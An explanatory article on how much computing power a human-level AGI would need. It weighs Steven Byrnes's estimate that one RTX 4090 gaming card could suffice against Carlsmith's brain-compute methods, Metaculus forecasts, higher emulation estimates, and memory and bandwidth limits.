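# How much computing power would human-level AI need, and could a gaming graphics card be enough?

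## What is the question, and which quantities decide it?

The computing requirements of human-level AI are the amounts of arithmetic, memory and data movement a machine would need to think as well and as fast as a capable person. The target is artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work, including inventing new science. Most estimates start from either the human brain or the large language models behind today's chatbots. They range from an old home computer to a hall full of data-centre chips.

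A much-discussed estimate by Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the algorithms of the brain, falls between the two. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (January 2023) gives a 75% probability that a single then-current high-end gaming PC, with an Nvidia GeForce RTX 4090 graphics card, would be enough to run a human-level AGI at human speed. Human speed here means doing the work in about the time a capable person would take. Byrnes gave an 85% probability to the weaker claim that a high-end gaming PC on sale in 2033 would manage at least a fifth of that speed. He picked a gaming card partly because governments could hardly keep track of an AGI that fits on one.

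With both figures, Byrnes was describing the state of the art three years after it becomes widely known how to build an AGI that does science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann did. He did not forecast when anyone will find that method. He allowed more time if its discoverers keep it secret and less if the AGIs help to improve it.

Ten more years of chip development and a fivefold allowance on speed raise Byrnes's probability by only ten percentage points, so his remaining doubt must be mainly about having missed something that changes the estimate by a factor of a thousand or more, rather than about small factors. "Unknown unknowns" come second on his list of ways that could happen. In June 2024 he corrected two of his supporting arguments, both about memory, but kept the probabilities.

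A year later, in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Byrnes extended the guess from running such a system to training it from scratch, again on something like one consumer gaming card. This claim is much bolder and has less support. He gave no probability for it and referred readers to the 2023 essay for his reasoning, but that essay is nearly all about running an AGI and covers training only in a short side note.

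### How far apart the estimates are

People usually measure computing power in FLOP/s, the number of floating-point operations a machine performs in a second. A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two decimal numbers. The figures are so large that people write them as powers of ten, so 1e14 is a 1 followed by 14 zeros. An RTX 4090 performs about 8.3e13 FLOP/s.

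Byrnes's figure for a human-level AGI is 1e14 FLOP/s, which he considers a very conservative upper bound and which is about what the card delivers. He adjusted an estimate of the brain's computing from Carlsmith (2020), *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a report for the grant-maker then named Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and thought it more likely than not that 1e15 FLOP/s is enough to match the brain, given the right software. He put the chance that more than 1e21 FLOP/s is needed at under 10%. He also pointed out that it is easier to show that some amount is enough than that it is necessary. So neither number is a minimum, and a cleverer design than the brain's might need far less.

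Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher known for his warnings about AI, thinks it would. In a dialogue that Byrnes quotes, Yudkowsky said that a superintelligence could probably run human-equivalent thinking on a 286, an Intel chip from 1982. He added that he wouldn't be surprised if human ingenuity eventually got AGI onto a home computer from 1995, though it might take a hundred years or a thousand. A 1995 machine performed about 1e8 operations per second, a millionth of Byrnes's figure. Byrnes knew of no written argument for either remark. He objects that the 286 can address only 16 megabytes of memory, and he doubts that so little stored knowledge could support human-equivalent work in a complicated world.

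Forecasters on the site Metaculus give much higher figures. Aguirre (2019), in *How many FLOPS for human-level AGI?*, asked them to predict the FLOP/s needed to replicate human-level intelligence. When Byrnes wrote, the median of 108 forecasters was 3e17, equal to about 3,600 RTX 4090s. By November 2025 the same question, retitled *What will the necessary computational power to replicate human mental capability* (2019), had 126 forecasters and a median of 1.6e17. That change is small compared with the disagreement among forecasters, whose quartiles were 3.5e14 and 5.4e19, or roughly four and 650,000 gaming cards.

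That median is weak evidence. The question stays open until 2075, so the forecasts haven't yet been checked against the answer. Byrnes read through the comments in 2023 and found that only Aguirre himself gave a specific argument for such high numbers, based on the minimum energy that a computation physically requires.

### Running, training and memory

Training a system means producing it, and running it means using it once it is finished. Training can take far more computation. Carlsmith gives the example of ResNet-152, a program that recognises images. Labelling one picture takes about 1e10 FLOP, while training the program took about 1e19, a billion times more. Training takes more because developers run the network on a vast number of examples and adjust it as they go.

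The two quantities are also measured in different units. Running compute is a rate, in FLOP/s, because an AGI must compute fast enough to think at human speed. Training compute is a total, in FLOP, which a developer can complete quickly on many chips or slowly on a few. Older forecasts, such as those of Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil, depended on when computers would match the brain's computing power. Carlsmith replies that hardware that can run a mind is of little use to anyone who lacks the hardware and data to train one.

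For language models, two quantities fix most of the bill. A neural network stores what it has learned in parameters, adjustable numbers that engineers also call weights. It reads and writes text in tokens, each roughly three quarters of a word. Two rules of thumb connect these to computing:

- Running compute ≈ 2 × parameters, for each token
- Training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The 2 is there because each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition for every token that passes through the network. Training adds a backward pass, in which the computer works out how each parameter should change to reduce the error. The backward pass costs about twice as much as the forward one, and 2 + 4 makes 6. (Some models switch on only a fraction of their parameters for any given token. For those, only the active ones count.)

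GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens. Training it therefore took 6 × 1.75e11 × 3e11, or about 3e23 FLOP, which would take one RTX 4090 120 years at full speed. Running the model takes only 2 × 1.75e11 = 3.5e11 FLOP per token. At ten tokens a second, which is faster than people talk, that is 3.5e12 FLOP/s, or about 4% of the card's arithmetic capacity.

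GPT-3 doesn't fit on an RTX 4090, however. At two bytes per parameter, its weights fill 350 gigabytes, and the card has 24 gigabytes of memory. Even with enough memory, the card would be limited by its memory bandwidth, the number of bytes per second that a chip can move between its memory and its arithmetic units. The chip has to read all the weights to produce one token, which would take about a third of a second at the card's rate of about 1,000 gigabytes per second. The model would therefore write about three tokens a second, and the arithmetic units would be idle about 99% of the time.

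Data centres avoid much of this waste by batching, which means serving many users at once so that each reading of the weights is used for all of them. An AGI following a single train of thought on one card can't do this, because it has no other requests to batch.

A FLOP/s figure alone is therefore not enough to answer the question. To isolate one quantity, Carlsmith assumed adequate memory and bandwidth, and he warned readers against inferring from his numbers which actual computers could match a person. In one example from his report, the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich ran a large brain simulation but lacked the 10,000 terabytes needed to store all the connection strengths, so he had to regenerate the simulated brain's anatomy at every time step.

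### What the chips can do

A chip's arithmetic rate depends on precision, the number of bits it uses for each number. Using fewer bits makes arithmetic faster but less exact, so a quoted rate is hard to interpret without its precision.

| Chip | Peak arithmetic rate (FLOP/s) | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090 (gaming, 2022) | 8.3e13 at 32 bits; 6.6e14 at 8 bits | 24 GB | 1,008 GB/s | $1,599 at launch |
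| RTX 5090 (gaming, 2025) | 1.05e14 at 32 bits; 8.4e14 at 8 bits; 1.7e15 at 4 bits | 32 GB | 1,792 GB/s | $1,999 at launch; from $6,599 in autumn 2026 |
| Blackwell Ultra (data centre) | 1.5e16 at 4 bits | 288 GB | 8,000 GB/s | No public list price |

The gaming cards' specifications are from NVIDIA, which also rates its Blackwell Ultra chip at 15,000 trillion operations per second at 4 bits. The launch prices are from TechPowerUp. All the rates are peaks, which chips approach only on large, regular blocks of multiplication. The 8-bit rates assume the chip keeps its running sums at 16 bits, and they halve if it uses 32-bit sums.

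Byrnes's comparison used the 32-bit rate. At 8 bits the same card is eight times faster, which brings it most of the way to Carlsmith's 1e15. The tenfold difference between the two brain-based estimates is therefore only slightly larger than the eightfold difference between the card's 8-bit and 32-bit rates. Many language models run on 8-bit arithmetic, but whether a mind can is a separate question.

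At 4 bits, the Blackwell Ultra data-centre chip is about nine times as fast as the best gaming card and has nine times the memory. That difference is small compared with the spread of the estimates. If the Metaculus median is right, neither one Blackwell Ultra nor a few dozen gaming cards will be enough.

Progress in gaming cards has been slow lately. The RTX 5090 improves on the 4090 by 27% in 32-bit arithmetic and by 78% in bandwidth. It remains the most powerful consumer card, with no replacement likely before 2028, according to Tom's Hardware's *This could be your last chance to grab an RTX 5090*. That date is uncertain, because Ahmed (2026), in *Nvidia's next-gen RTX 60 GPUs might not be released until 2028*, traces it to a prominent leaker. Prices have also risen. The cheapest RTX 5090 in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia RTX 5090 stock returns to Newegg with 21 models* cost more than three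 times the launch price, and TechSpot's *GPU Prices Are Spiraling Out of Control* (2026) found that graphics cards in general cost 35% more than three months before. Byrnes's claim about 2033 assumed business as usual in the chip industry. The top gaming PC of that year may be less powerful than he expected, though this matters little if he is right that the 2023 one is already enough.

### What counts as human-level

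Different tasks need very different amounts of computing, and how hard a task seems to people is a poor guide to how much it needs. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher whom Byrnes quotes, observed in 2018 that a program with a "brain" far smaller than an insect's can play chess much better than any human. He thought science makes better use of the human brain than chess does, but nobody knows how much better. He found it conceivable that a crow-level intelligence designed for science would beat people at science quite badly.

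Byrnes requires an AI that can invent new science and technology at von Neumann's level. In 2025 he added a commercial test, that an AGI should be able to write a business plan, found a company and bring it to $1 billion a year in revenue with no human intervention. Aguirre's terms on Metaculus are looser. A full brain emulation would count, as would an AI that passes a strong Turing test (passing as human under expert questioning) or a computer system that matches human intelligence, provided that the speed is comparable to a person's.

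Byrnes thinks that von Neumann-level science, the higher bar, may well require less compute than passing the Metaculus test. An enormous language model, with a few additions, might pass the test by brute force, and running it would then take enormous compute. He is fairly confident that von Neumann-level science will take important new ideas, and he expects an AI with those ideas to need far less compute to run. If the missing ideas make an AI more capable without reducing the compute it needs, or if no ideas are missing and developers reach von Neumann's level by enlarging what they have, then the harder task needs more compute and a gaming card is much less likely to be enough.

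### The first system and later ones

An estimate also needs a date, because the first program to do something new usually uses more computing power than it needs, and engineers then spend years finding out which parts they can shrink or drop. The first human-level AGI could therefore fill a data centre, and a later one could run on a gaming card.

Time for refinement does not explain why the Metaculus forecasters' median estimate is 3,000 times higher than Byrnes's. By his account, their question is about the computing needed five years after the first demonstration, which allows roughly as much time for refinement as his own three years from the point when the method is widely known.

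## How much computing does a human brain do?

The human brain does the full range of human intellectual work on about 20 watts. If a program could reproduce everything useful the brain does at some number of FLOP/s, human-level AGI cannot need more than that number. It may need much less. Carlsmith compares this to counting the bricks in an old bridge, which shows how many are enough to build a new one but not the minimum needed.

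The brain sets this upper limit only for engineers who know how it works. Others may need far more computing than the brain uses, which is the first doubt Byrnes lists in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*. Researchers might miss some principle that saves the brain many orders of magnitude of computing, and make up for it with scale.

People disagree about which way evolution should shift the estimate. Some expect machines to become far more efficient than the brain, because there was little selection pressure for people to be good at writing code or inventing technology. Others expect machines to lag behind the brain for a long time, because they think evolution gave it a great deal of finely tuned machinery, as if a learning program had trained on millions of lifetimes instead of one.

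Byrnes mostly rejects the argument from fine tuning. He thinks the built-in part consists of things such as settings and network layouts, which a small team of programmers could find by trial and error. He also isn't very hopeful about easy gains, because he thinks most proposed improvements on the brain are either things it already does or worse designs. Leaving out irrelevant work such as smell might halve the computing needed. He thinks switching from cells to silicon matters more. Neurons pass signals very slowly, and he regards the whole cerebellum, the densely packed structure at the back of the brain, as a workaround for that delay. These opinions come from his own theory of how the brain works, and he offers no measurements to support them.

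### Carlsmith's four methods

In *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, a summary of his longer report, Carlsmith (2020) described four ways to estimate how much computing a human brain does.

| Method | Starting point | FLOP/s for the whole brain |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic | Signals passing between neurons | 1e13 to 1e17 |
| Functional (retina) | Detecting edges and motion | 1e12 to 1e15 |
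| Functional (retina) | Neural networks that predict retinal cells | 1e16 to 1e20 |
| Functional (visual cortex) | Image-recognition programs | 1e13 to 3e17 |
| Limit | Minimum energy needed to erase a bit | At most 1e19 to 7e21 |
| Communication | Speed at which the brain moves information | 1e14 or less, or 1e16 to 3e17 |

In the functional method, a researcher picks a part of the brain whose job a program can already do, and scales up the computing power that job takes to the whole brain. Moravec chose the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, and estimated that its work takes 1e9 calculations per second. The whole brain is between a thousand and a million times larger, depending on whether you compare mass, volume, neurons, synapses or energy use. But Moravec counted only detecting edges and motion, and the retina also adapts to changing light and anticipates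 where a moving object will go. Neural networks that predict the output of retinal cells need something like 1e13 to 1e14 FLOP/s for a whole retina, which is why the two retina rows in the table differ so much.

An estimate based on the visual cortex falls nearer the middle. An image-recognition program called EfficientNet-B2 uses about 1e9 FLOP per picture, and people can recognise about ten pictures a second, so matching their speed takes 1e10 FLOP/s. Carlsmith then guessed what share of the brain does comparable work and how much more computing the program would need to match human vision, though he calls these guesses "very made-up". His middle guesses, 0.01% to 0.1% of the brain and 100 times the computing, put the whole brain at between 1e15 and 1e16 FLOP/s.

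Carlsmith spent the least time on estimates based on communication. Christiano made a rough comparison of how fast information moves in the brain and in a V100, a data-centre chip that runs at about 1e14 FLOP/s, and found the brain no faster. The research group AI Impacts took the ratio of communication to arithmetic in eight supercomputers and applied it to the brain, which gave an estimate at least a hundred times higher. Carlsmith did not vet either estimate.

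He concluded that 1e15 FLOP/s is probably enough and that more than 1e21 is very unlikely to be needed. This is a personal judgement based on all four methods, with most weight on the mechanistic one. He is a philosopher by training, and he warned that the experts who agreed to talk to him probably leaned towards low figures.

### The energy limit

The limit method comes from physics. Landauer's principle, named after the physicist Rolf Landauer, states that erasing one bit of information releases at least a certain amount of heat:

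minimum energy per bit = kT ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At body temperature, erasing a bit takes at least about 3e-21 joules, so a computer running on the brain's 20 watts could erase at most 7e21 bits per second. If each FLOP erases one bit, the limit is 7e21 FLOP/s. It falls to about 1e21 for 8-bit arithmetic, and to about 1e19 for current designs of arithmetic circuits.

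This doesn't strictly cap what a computer would need to match the brain. In theory, a machine can do arbitrarily complicated computations while erasing very few bits, and nobody has shown that the brain's operations resemble FLOPs. Still, several experts Carlsmith consulted were confident that the true requirement is far below the limit.

Aguirre's argument for high figures on Metaculus depends on the brain being close to the Landauer limit. He would be surprised if biology had not come within a couple of orders of magnitude of it. There is some precedent in living cells, where the machinery that assembles proteins uses only about ten times the theoretical minimum energy, according to work that Carlsmith cites.

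Neurons seem to be much less efficient. Byrnes points out that a nerve fibre spends energy along its whole length just to move a signal, which involves no irreversible computation. A typical spike in the cortex releases 1e10 to 1e11 times kT. If the brain were near the limit, each spike would have to represent millions of FLOP of unavoidable work, which he finds implausible. A 1998 study that Carlsmith cites estimated that neurons and synapses use 1e5 to 1e8 times the thermodynamic minimum. Dividing 7e21 by those factors gives 7e13 to 7e16 bit operations per second, which is within the mechanistic method's range. Aguirre's argument therefore gives little reason to expect that 1e20 FLOP/s or more is needed.

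### Counting signals at synapses

A neuron signals by firing a spike, a brief electrical pulse that travels down a fibre to the neuron's synapses. There it usually triggers the release of chemicals that make the next neuron more or less likely to fire. The mechanistic method puts a price on each of these events:

FLOP/s = synapses × spikes per synapse per second × FLOP per spike

| Inputs | Synapses | Spikes per second | FLOP per spike | Total FLOP/s |
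|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, low | 1e14 | 0.1 | 1 | 1e13 |
| Middle of each range | 3e14 | 0.3 | 10 | 1e15 |
| Carlsmith, high | 1e15 | 1 | 100 | 1e17 |
| Byrnes | 1e14 | 0.1 | 1 | 1e13, then divided by about 100 |

The middle row takes the midpoint of each range on a logarithmic scale, and it comes out at Carlsmith's own best guess.

The firing rate is the number with the best evidence. Spikes use energy, and in 2003 the neuroscientist Peter Lennie calculated that the brain's energy supply can support an average of 0.16 per second for each neuron in the cortex. The figure rises to 0.94 if every assumption errs towards spikes using less energy. At 1.8 per second, firing would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. Many older estimates assumed about 100 spikes per second, which alone makes them at least a hundred times too high. Some of the neuroscientists Carlsmith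 interviewed still work with 1 to 10 per second, but electrodes tend to pick up the most active cells, which can make the average look too high. By one estimate, more than 90% of the neurons in a cat's primary visual cortex hardly fire at all.

Synapses are harder to count because they are visible only under an electron microscope and start to decay soon after death. Textbooks give 1,000 to 10,000 synapses per neuron, so a brain with about 1e11 neurons would have 1e14 to 1e15. AI Impacts estimates the total at 1.8e14 to 3.2e14.

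How much computation to count for each spike is mostly a matter of judgement. In the simplest model, a spike adds the strength of its synapse to the receiving neuron's voltage, which takes one addition, or 1 FLOP. The addition doesn't need to be precise, since published estimates of what a synapse can store range from under one bit to about five, and Carlsmith guesses that 8-bit arithmetic would be enough. But the effect of a real spike rises and fades over some milliseconds, and one researcher allows 40 FLOP to follow that curve. Carlsmith's upper figure of 100 FLOP covers this and leaves a margin for whatever else the simple model omits.

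The estimate also has to include learning. Simple models of how synapses change with experience use 1 to 10 FLOP per spike, and Carlsmith allows up to 100, but he counts this among the largest uncertainties in the method. He expects the brain's other signals to add little. For example, a nerve ending may fire about 400 times before it releases one packet of neuropeptides, chemical messengers that drift through the tissue to whole groups of cells. Glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, are about as numerous as neurons, but by one estimate each uses only 3% as much energy.

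### How often to update each neuron

The method also has to cover the computing needed to work out whether each neuron fires. The brain has at least a thousand times as many synapses as neurons, so this may add little to the total, depending on how often the computer has to do it.

The Hodgkin–Huxley model, a classic set of equations for the currents that flow through a neuron's membrane, takes about 1,200 FLOP per millisecond of simulated time. Running it continuously for 1e11 neurons takes about 1e17 FLOP/s. Running one millisecond of the model only when a neuron fires, at Lennie's rate of 0.16 times a second, takes about 2e13 FLOP/s. The two totals differ by a factor of several thousand, and the biology doesn't settle whether to run the model continuously or only when neurons fire. A much simpler model by Izhikevich takes 13 FLOP per millisecond, which is still 1.3e15 FLOP/s for all the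 neurons if it runs continuously.

The same choice arises for synapses. Carlsmith counts computation at a synapse only when a spike arrives. Many brain simulations instead update every synapse at every time step, which requires at least 1e17 to 1e18 FLOP/s with one-millisecond steps. He treats the updates to idle synapses as an engineering problem that better hardware could avoid, though graphics cards are poor at skipping them.

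This matters for Byrnes's estimate, which doesn't count firing decisions separately. Running Izhikevich's model continuously would take about 16 times the computing power an RTX 4090 can deliver at 32 bits. Christiano suggested avoiding this by letting a neuron's inputs accumulate over many time steps, then calculating in one go when it would have fired. If that works, the omission has little effect on Byrnes's estimate.

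### Byrnes's reductions

Byrnes starts from Carlsmith's formula and prefers the lowest value for each of the three inputs.

He uses 1e14 synapses rather than 1e15 because the higher figure seems to come from an unexplained number in a talk by the neuroscientist Henry Markram, and from a calculation that rounds up several times. That calculation also treats every neuron as a pyramidal cell of the cortex, which has thousands of synapses, but more than half of the brain's neurons are tiny granule cells in the cerebellum with about 15 inputs each. The evidence favors his estimate over 1e15, although AI Impacts's count is two or three times his.

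Byrnes's rate of 0.1 spikes per second is close to Lennie's estimate for the cortex. Multiplying AI Impacts's lower synapse count by Lennie's rate gives about 3e13 spikes arriving at the brain's synapses per second. That is three times Byrnes's preferred figure but within his range of 1e13 to 1e14.

He counts each spike as 1 FLOP and suspects that the true figure may be far lower. He cites a paper on pyramidal cells in which the dendrites, the branches that receive a neuron's input, perform only a handful of AND and OR operations. He also strongly suspects that the dendrites do other things. The paper offers a plausible theory of one cell type, which is weak evidence for a figure that has to apply across the brain.

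Byrnes then divides this total of 1e13 FLOP/s by a further factor of perhaps 100, because he expects that running the algorithm neurons carry out takes less computing than simulating the neurons themselves. He gives the example of a laptop, which can multiply two numbers directly in a few clock cycles but takes orders of magnitude longer to get the same answer by simulating every transistor in a pocket calculator's chip.

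In December 2025 he added a second example. The Super Nintendo, a games console from 1990, ran at about 3 megahertz. A programmer trying to reproduce it perfectly struggled to reach full speed on a 3-gigahertz PC, whose clock was a thousand times faster. Yet in the 1990s people played its games on 25-megahertz PCs, using emulators that copied the console less exactly and needed patches for some games. A program that simulates old arcade machines transistor by transistor could not run *Pong*, from 1972, at full speed on the fastest PC of 2011.

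Carlsmith gives a similar example of how far off the mechanistic method could be. Suppose someone who didn't understand the V100 chip counted 1 FLOP per transistor per clock tick. With 2e10 transistors and 1e9 ticks per second, they would estimate 2e19 FLOP/s, which is 200,000 times what the chip can do.

These examples show that simulating a machine at too low a level can waste enormous amounts of computing, but not that the waste is a factor of 100 for the brain. Byrnes acknowledges that he doesn't justify that number. Chip designers also work hard to make the details of a transistor irrelevant to the program, whereas nobody designed the brain with that aim. A budget of 1 FLOP per spike already ignores nearly everything about a synapse except its strength, so it may already include part of the saving from simulating the brain at a higher level.

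Some direct evidence from brains suggests that a computer could do their work with less computation. Recordings from local networks of thousands of neurons suggest that their joint activity varies along only about ten independent dimensions. If many neurons carry the same information because each one is unreliable, a computer could track the shared quantity instead of each cell. Carlsmith did not have time to pursue this, and put it first among the things he would look into next.

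Byrnes's published figure of 1e14 FLOP/s doesn't depend on the factor of 100. It equals the top of his range for spikes per second, at 1 FLOP per spike, so the factor is a safety margin. The margin would matter if a spike requires more computation than he thinks. At 3e13 spikes per second and 100 FLOP per spike, the brain would do 3e15 FLOP/s, which is the peak 8-bit rate of about five RTX 4090s.

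### The case for much higher numbers

Some researchers start from the opposite assumption, that any biological detail might matter until someone shows that it doesn't. In 2008 Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford, estimated the cost of whole brain emulation, which means copying a brain in software closely enough that the copy behaves like the original. Carlsmith reports their figures for several levels of detail:

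| Level of detail | FLOP/s |
|---|---|
| Populations of neurons | 1e15 |
| Individual spiking neurons | 1e18 |
| The cell's chemistry (metabolome) | 1e25 |
| States of protein complexes | 1e27 |
| Random behaviour of single molecules | 1e43 |

In an informal poll at a 2007 workshop on brain emulation, the consensus was that emulation would require a level of detail somewhere between spiking neurons and the metabolome, or 1e18 to 1e25 FLOP/s. Carlsmith considers these figures very rough and notes that the people who attend such a workshop are not a neutral sample. Emulation is also a more demanding goal than AGI, because it is meant to reproduce a particular brain, while an AGI only has to perform the same tasks.

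In a 2015 blog post, the machine-learning researcher Tim Dettmers estimated that the brain performs at least 1e21 FLOP/s. He argued that a single neuron does as much computing as a small convolutional network, the kind of program used to recognise images, because its dendrites produce their own spikes and so process signals before they reach the cell body. He left out glia, electrical synapses, gene regulation and much else, all of which would raise the estimate. He rejected the suggestion that engineers might find a method that needs less computing, arguing that evolution strongly optimises the organ that uses the most energy and that it is arrogant to expect to outdo a brain whose learning rule nobody knows.

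His number comes almost entirely from the cerebellum's Purkinje cells, of which there are about 1e8. He gives each cell 100,000 inputs and 10,000 dendritic branches, and multiplies each of those figures by five time steps. At 200 firings per second, this gives 5e20 multiplications and 5e20 additions per second, which together are within 10% of his total.

The weak point is multiplying inputs by branches, which counts every possible pairing of a synapse with a branch, even though each synapse sits on only one branch. A program could first add up the inputs on each branch and then combine the branches, which takes about 110,000 steps instead of a billion. That change brings the total down to about 1e17 FLOP/s. Placing nearly all of the brain's computing in the cerebellum is also odd. A few people are born without a cerebellum, and although some have severe difficulties, some reports, which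 other researchers dispute, describe little or no effect on intelligence.

The best experimental support for a high figure comes from David Beniaguev and colleagues, who trained neural networks to imitate a detailed computer model of one large pyramidal cell. Given random inputs at the cell's synapses, the networks had to predict its voltage and its spikes to the millisecond. Small networks failed, and the one that succeeded in the 2020 draft had seven layers. The version published in 2021 put the requirement at five to eight. When the researchers removed the NMDA receptors from the cell model, a network with a single hidden layer was enough, so most of the difficulty comes from how those receptors respond to voltage.

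Carlsmith scaled this up to a whole brain. The seven-layer network performs about 1e7 multiplications and as many additions per millisecond, or 2e10 FLOP/s. For 1e11 neurons, that makes 2e21 FLOP/s. He thinks it is less than 10% likely that this much is necessary.

He doesn't treat the result as strong evidence, for several reasons. The researchers describe their network's size as an upper bound and expect that a smaller one could do the job. They also demanded a very exact match, though nobody knows how exact a match thinking requires. In a 2003 study of a different cell model, a two-layer network accounted for 94% of the variation in the cell's output. A neuron also can't necessarily do everything that the network predicting it can do. A hurricane, for example, can't do the work of the supercomputer needed to predict it. Beniaguev and colleagues proposed testing this by teaching a single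 living neuron to recognise handwritten digits. Christiano is very sceptical that a neuron could learn to do this.

Scaling up from one cell to the whole brain is also doubtful, because the modeled cell has 1,278 synaptic inputs, while the granule cells that make up more than half of the brain's neurons have about 15. If only the 10 to 20 billion neurons of the cortex need such a network, the total drops to between 2e20 and 4e20 FLOP/s. The experiment also gives Byrnes some support, because the network, which copies what a neuron does instead of how it does it, ran about 2,000 times faster than the biological model it imitated.

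Dario Amodei, who advised Carlsmith on the report and now heads Anthropic, gave a more general reason to doubt that dendrites add much computation. Dendrites branch like a tree, so they can't combine their inputs in arbitrary ways. For a neuron with 1,000 inputs, adding them up and applying one simple rule for firing takes about 1,010 FLOP. Splitting the inputs among ten branches, each with its own rule, takes about 1,120. The argument is weaker if the branches need updating every millisecond while the inputs need processing only when a spike arrives. In that case, a hundred branches per neuron could increase the computation a hundredfold.

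Carlsmith still thinks dendrites are probably the largest uncertainty in how much computing it takes to work out when a neuron fires. A complete working model of a simple animal would help, because researchers could remove details one at a time and see which ones the model's behaviour depends on. The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. But when Carlsmith wrote, nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like a real one across a wide range of situations, and computing power did not seem to be the main obstacle.

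## Can a gaming card hold and move enough information?

If Byrnes's estimate of 1e14 FLOP/s is right, an RTX 4090 can do arithmetic about fast enough, and memory may be the tighter limit. The card reads about 1e12 bytes a second from memory, so a program must do roughly 80 to 650 operations for each byte it reads, depending on numerical precision, to keep the arithmetic units busy.

A language model writing for one user does far fewer operations per byte. It needs 2 FLOP per weight for each token, so if each weight takes up one byte, the card does 2 operations per byte. *Pipeline-Native Transformers* (2026) calculates that this rises to 4 if each weight is compressed to half a byte.

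### One reading of the weights per token

Suppose a model's weights fill 20 GB of the card's 24 GB, and the card reads all of them once for each token:

tokens per second = bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token = 1,008 ÷ 20 ≈ 50

Fifty tokens per second is much faster than people talk. But at one byte per parameter, the model has 20 billion parameters, and writing 50 tokens takes only 2e12 FLOP. That is 0.3% of what the card could do in a second at 8 bits, and 2% of Byrnes's 1e14 FLOP/s. An AGI that needed 1e14 FLOP/s could run on this card only if it used each byte about 100 times each time it read it from memory.

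Real programs run slower than the formula's limit. In *LLMs or Naive Bayes?* (2026), a model with 1.5 billion parameters reached about 63% of the limit on an RTX 3090, an older gaming card. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) reports 81% for the L4, a modest data-centre chip, but only 27% for the H100, which has eleven times the bandwidth. The H100 spent most of its time waiting for the computer's main processor to launch each step.

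Batching spreads the cost of each reading over several users. For the 20 GB model, ignoring everything except the weights, the arithmetic is:

| Users at once | Tokens per second for each user | Tokens per second in total | Share of 8-bit arithmetic used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 0.3% |
| 10 | 50 | 500 | 3% |
| 100 | 50 | 5,000 | 30% |
| 330 | 50 | 16,500 | 100% |

In practice the gain runs out earlier, because a language model also stores a record of the text so far, called the key-value cache, and rereads it for every new token. Each user has a separate cache, so batching doesn't reduce this reading. With long texts the caches can take up as much memory as the weights or more, according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026). On the 4090 in this example, 330 users would have to share the remaining 4 GB. Each would get about 12 megabytes, enough for only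 a few sentences in a typical model.

*PAPI* (2025) describes a system that guesses each user's next eight tokens. In that system, above about 32 users, arithmetic rather than bandwidth limits the layers whose weights all users share, but bandwidth still limits the part that reads the caches. *Mind the Memory Gap* (2025) questions the common assumption that output levels off at large batches because the chip has reached its arithmetic limit.

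The guessing helps a single user too. A small model drafts the next few tokens, and the large one checks them all in one pass through its weights. Reading text also requires less data movement per token than writing it, because the model can process many tokens of a prompt together. For the Qwen3 model, writing requires about 100 times as many bytes per FLOP as reading a prompt, according to *FengHuang* (2025). So an AGI with one train of thought could get some of the benefit of batching, as long as parts of its work don't depend on each other.

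### How much does a person remember?

Byrnes thinks 1e12 bytes a second is plenty, because a human-level mind may not have much stored information to read. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, he estimated that an adult brain stores 10 GB or less.

He started from GPT-3, whose weights he guessed would compress to about 100 GB with little loss. He also guessed that GPT-3 holds 100 times as much information as any person does about subjects such as grammar, vocabulary, celebrity gossip and insects, so a person would hold about 1 GB of it. From brain scans and studies of brain damage, he estimated that at least a tenth or so of the cortex mainly stores this kind of information, so the whole cortex would hold about 10 GB. As a rough check, someone who permanently stored 100 bits every second for 25 years would accumulate 10 GB, which seemed to him, if anything, too high.

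If that is right, an RTX 4090 could read everything the person knows 100 times a second. Byrnes says he has no tight argument that this is enough for thinking at human speed, but he considers it very likely.

The estimate implies that the brain's 1e14 synapses store about a thousandth of a bit each. Byrnes suggests several reasons for this inefficiency. Synapses calculate as well as store information, so a fact used in 1,000 calculations might need 1,000 synapses. The visual cortex probably has to learn to detect edges separately for each small patch of the visual field, whereas an image-recognition program stores one edge detector and applies it everywhere. Neurons are also unreliable, so the brain may need spare copies.

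The estimate assumes that GPT-3 knows 100 times as much as a person, but nobody has measured this. If GPT-3 knows only ten times as much, the estimate becomes 100 GB. Cannell, whose objections come below, thought the factor of 100 implausible because people are more capable than GPT-3. Byrnes replied that people's main advantage over AI is in figuring out how to do unfamiliar things, which he attributes mostly to how they learn rather than how much they have stored.

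Byrnes raised the limit in June 2024, after a reader, Gunnar Zarncke, reminded him of Kim Peek, a memory savant who had supposedly memorised 9,000 books, or by some accounts 12,000, mostly word for word. Zarncke estimated a megabyte per book, or 9 GB for 9,000 books. Byrnes thought that good compression might reduce the text to 3 GB, but Peek also learned phone books, which compress badly, and nobody knows whether he stored words or images of the pages. Byrnes now prefers the weaker claim of 100 GB or less.

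He says the change has little effect on his conclusion, because he had already left room for error. It matters more for an RTX 4090, which holds 24 GB. If the store were 100 GB, at least 76 GB would have to sit in the PC's main memory. *Pipeline-Native Transformers* puts the speed of that memory at about 50 GB a second, so reading those 76 GB once would take about a second and a half. The card also needs room for short-term information. Byrnes expects that to be comparatively small, but even one byte for each of the cortex's 20 billion neurons would take up 20 GB.

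The second correction distinguished stored knowledge from spare capacity. A model with 1e11 parameters that has trained on a single token contains almost no knowledge but has the capacity to store a great deal. Byrnes came to think that learners need this spare capacity. He pictures the cortex as holding a small model of the world that the person believes, plus an enormous number of half-formed hypotheses, nearly all false, whose odds it tracks in case one turns out to be true. This would explain why developers get better results by training a large model and then compressing it than by training a small one from the start.

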